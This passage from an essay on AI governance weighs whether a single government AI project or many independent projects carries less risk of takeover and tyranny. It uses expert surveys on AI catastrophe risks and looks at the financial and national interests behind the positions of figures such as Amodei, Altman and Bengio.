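If a lead is decisive, somebody will end up in charge, and the government project lowers the chance that it will be a foreign dictator. If a lead isn't decisive, many independent projects can keep each other in check, and a government monopoly removes that protection. With these figures, the government project is safer if the chance of a decisive lead is above 50%. At 80%, the risk of tyranny is 19% with the government project and 25% with many projects. At 20%, the risks are 16% and 10%.

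Both men also rely on history, which AI could make a poor guide. Checks on American presidents have worked while the army needed soldiers, who could refuse to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove the need for them. Naam's evidence comes from technologies whose failures people survived, because nobody would be left to record a failure that killed everyone. Rod Deyo, a reader of Naam's essay, objected that diversity isn't automatically good and gave the example of a world with a wide variety of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

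### What surveys of experts can show

These are prominent individuals, and most other experts may think differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from 272 experts in 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 of the experts completed all three rounds.

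The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or harm to democracy on a comparable scale. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, and then assuming that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks.

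| Risk | Business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as racing | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts therefore put power centralization, the main danger of centralizing AI, at about the same level as misaligned AI and racing, two common reasons for centralizing it. The 95% confidence interval for power centralization runs from 12% to 25%, which is too wide to rank the three with much confidence. The experts expected precautions to help more with racing than with power centralization, which one participant called "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk". When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at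 26.8%.

These figures can't be used directly in the takeover and tyranny example, because the survey's definition of power centralization includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a $100 billion loss is far less serious than a permanent dictatorship. The experts may also have been unusually worried, because some nominated themselves and they rated only subjects they knew well. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

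The experts also weren't asked who should hold advanced AI. They gave AI developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for reducing the risks, which is compatible with one regulated project or with twenty. The averages don't show how individual experts weigh the dangers either. If half the panel gave misaligned AI 30% and power centralization 5%, and the other half did the reverse, both averages would be 17.5%. They would be the same if every expert gave 17.5% to both risks, even though the experts would then disagree much less.

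An earlier survey comes slightly closer to the question because it covered both risk and policy, although the policy question was about the speed of AI progress rather than centralization. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the long-term effects of AI that surpasses people. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still put at least a 5% chance on extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The researchers also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better.

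Neither survey directly tests why people with similar estimates disagree about centralization. To test this, a survey would ask each person how likely takeover and tyranny are with one project and with several, how bad each outcome would be, which arrangement they prefer, and where they work. If the estimates predicted people's preferences, and knowing their employers barely improved the prediction, the disagreement would mostly be about the premises in the first table.

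### Self-interest as a rival explanation

People may also favor whatever arrangement benefits them. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* cites estimates that quadrillions of dollars are at stake, along with enough political power to disrupt the world order.

Strict rules on open models could help Anthropic's business. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as an advertisement for Anthropic as the company that worries about safety. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, instead criticizes Amodei for warning about undemocratic countries with large data centers while letting such countries invest in his company, and for at first asking for little more than transparency laws despite expecting powerful AI within one or two years. This suggests that Anthropic chooses the warnings that hurt its business least.

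Some evidence also counts against this explanation. The transparency laws Amodei supported exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so they burden Anthropic more than its small competitors. Anthropic also put a $200 million contract at risk by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or for targeting by autonomous weapons. Amodei named AI companies as a danger in his essay, and told an interviewer in February that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, according to Fortune (2026). Such statements may be sincere, but they are weak evidence because they carry little risk. Amodei notes that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year when it publicly disagreed with the government.

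Supporters of openness have interests too. Wheatley reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to release open models partly so that they don't lose market share to Chinese ones. Sutskever's email shows that openness helped OpenAI recruit researchers early on. OpenAI later closed its best models as it became a leading company, as one would expect from a self-interested company. But Sutskever had also predicted this change on safety grounds, before OpenAI had anything valuable to sell. OpenAI's support for the July open letter, described earlier, is also hard to explain by interest alone.

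Altman's warning about control of AI by a few deserves the same scrutiny. OpenAI would benefit from less regulation, and it keeps its most powerful models closed. But his later support for common limits on development could cost the company money.

Several of the positions match national interests. An American government project would benefit the United States, and China's developers gain foreign users by releasing cheap open models. Canada doesn't lead the race, so it has more to gain from shared institutions. Bengio has no shareholders, but he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that needs funding and staff. Canada and Germany have committed over $200 million to it, and in October he urged researchers to leave the large companies for organizations like it.

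Financial interests can't explain the whole disagreement, because people with no AI products to sell also took both sides. Alexander was a psychiatrist with a blog when he opposed OpenAI's plan, and Hibbard was an academic when he defended open source AI. They disagreed about how quickly AI would improve and who could afford to build it.

Interests other than money can also bias people. Bengio writes that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He was a university professor at the time. Someone in his position could estimate the risk honestly and still be biased about the premises that determine how to respond, such as whether rivals would stop or whether his own field could be trusted.
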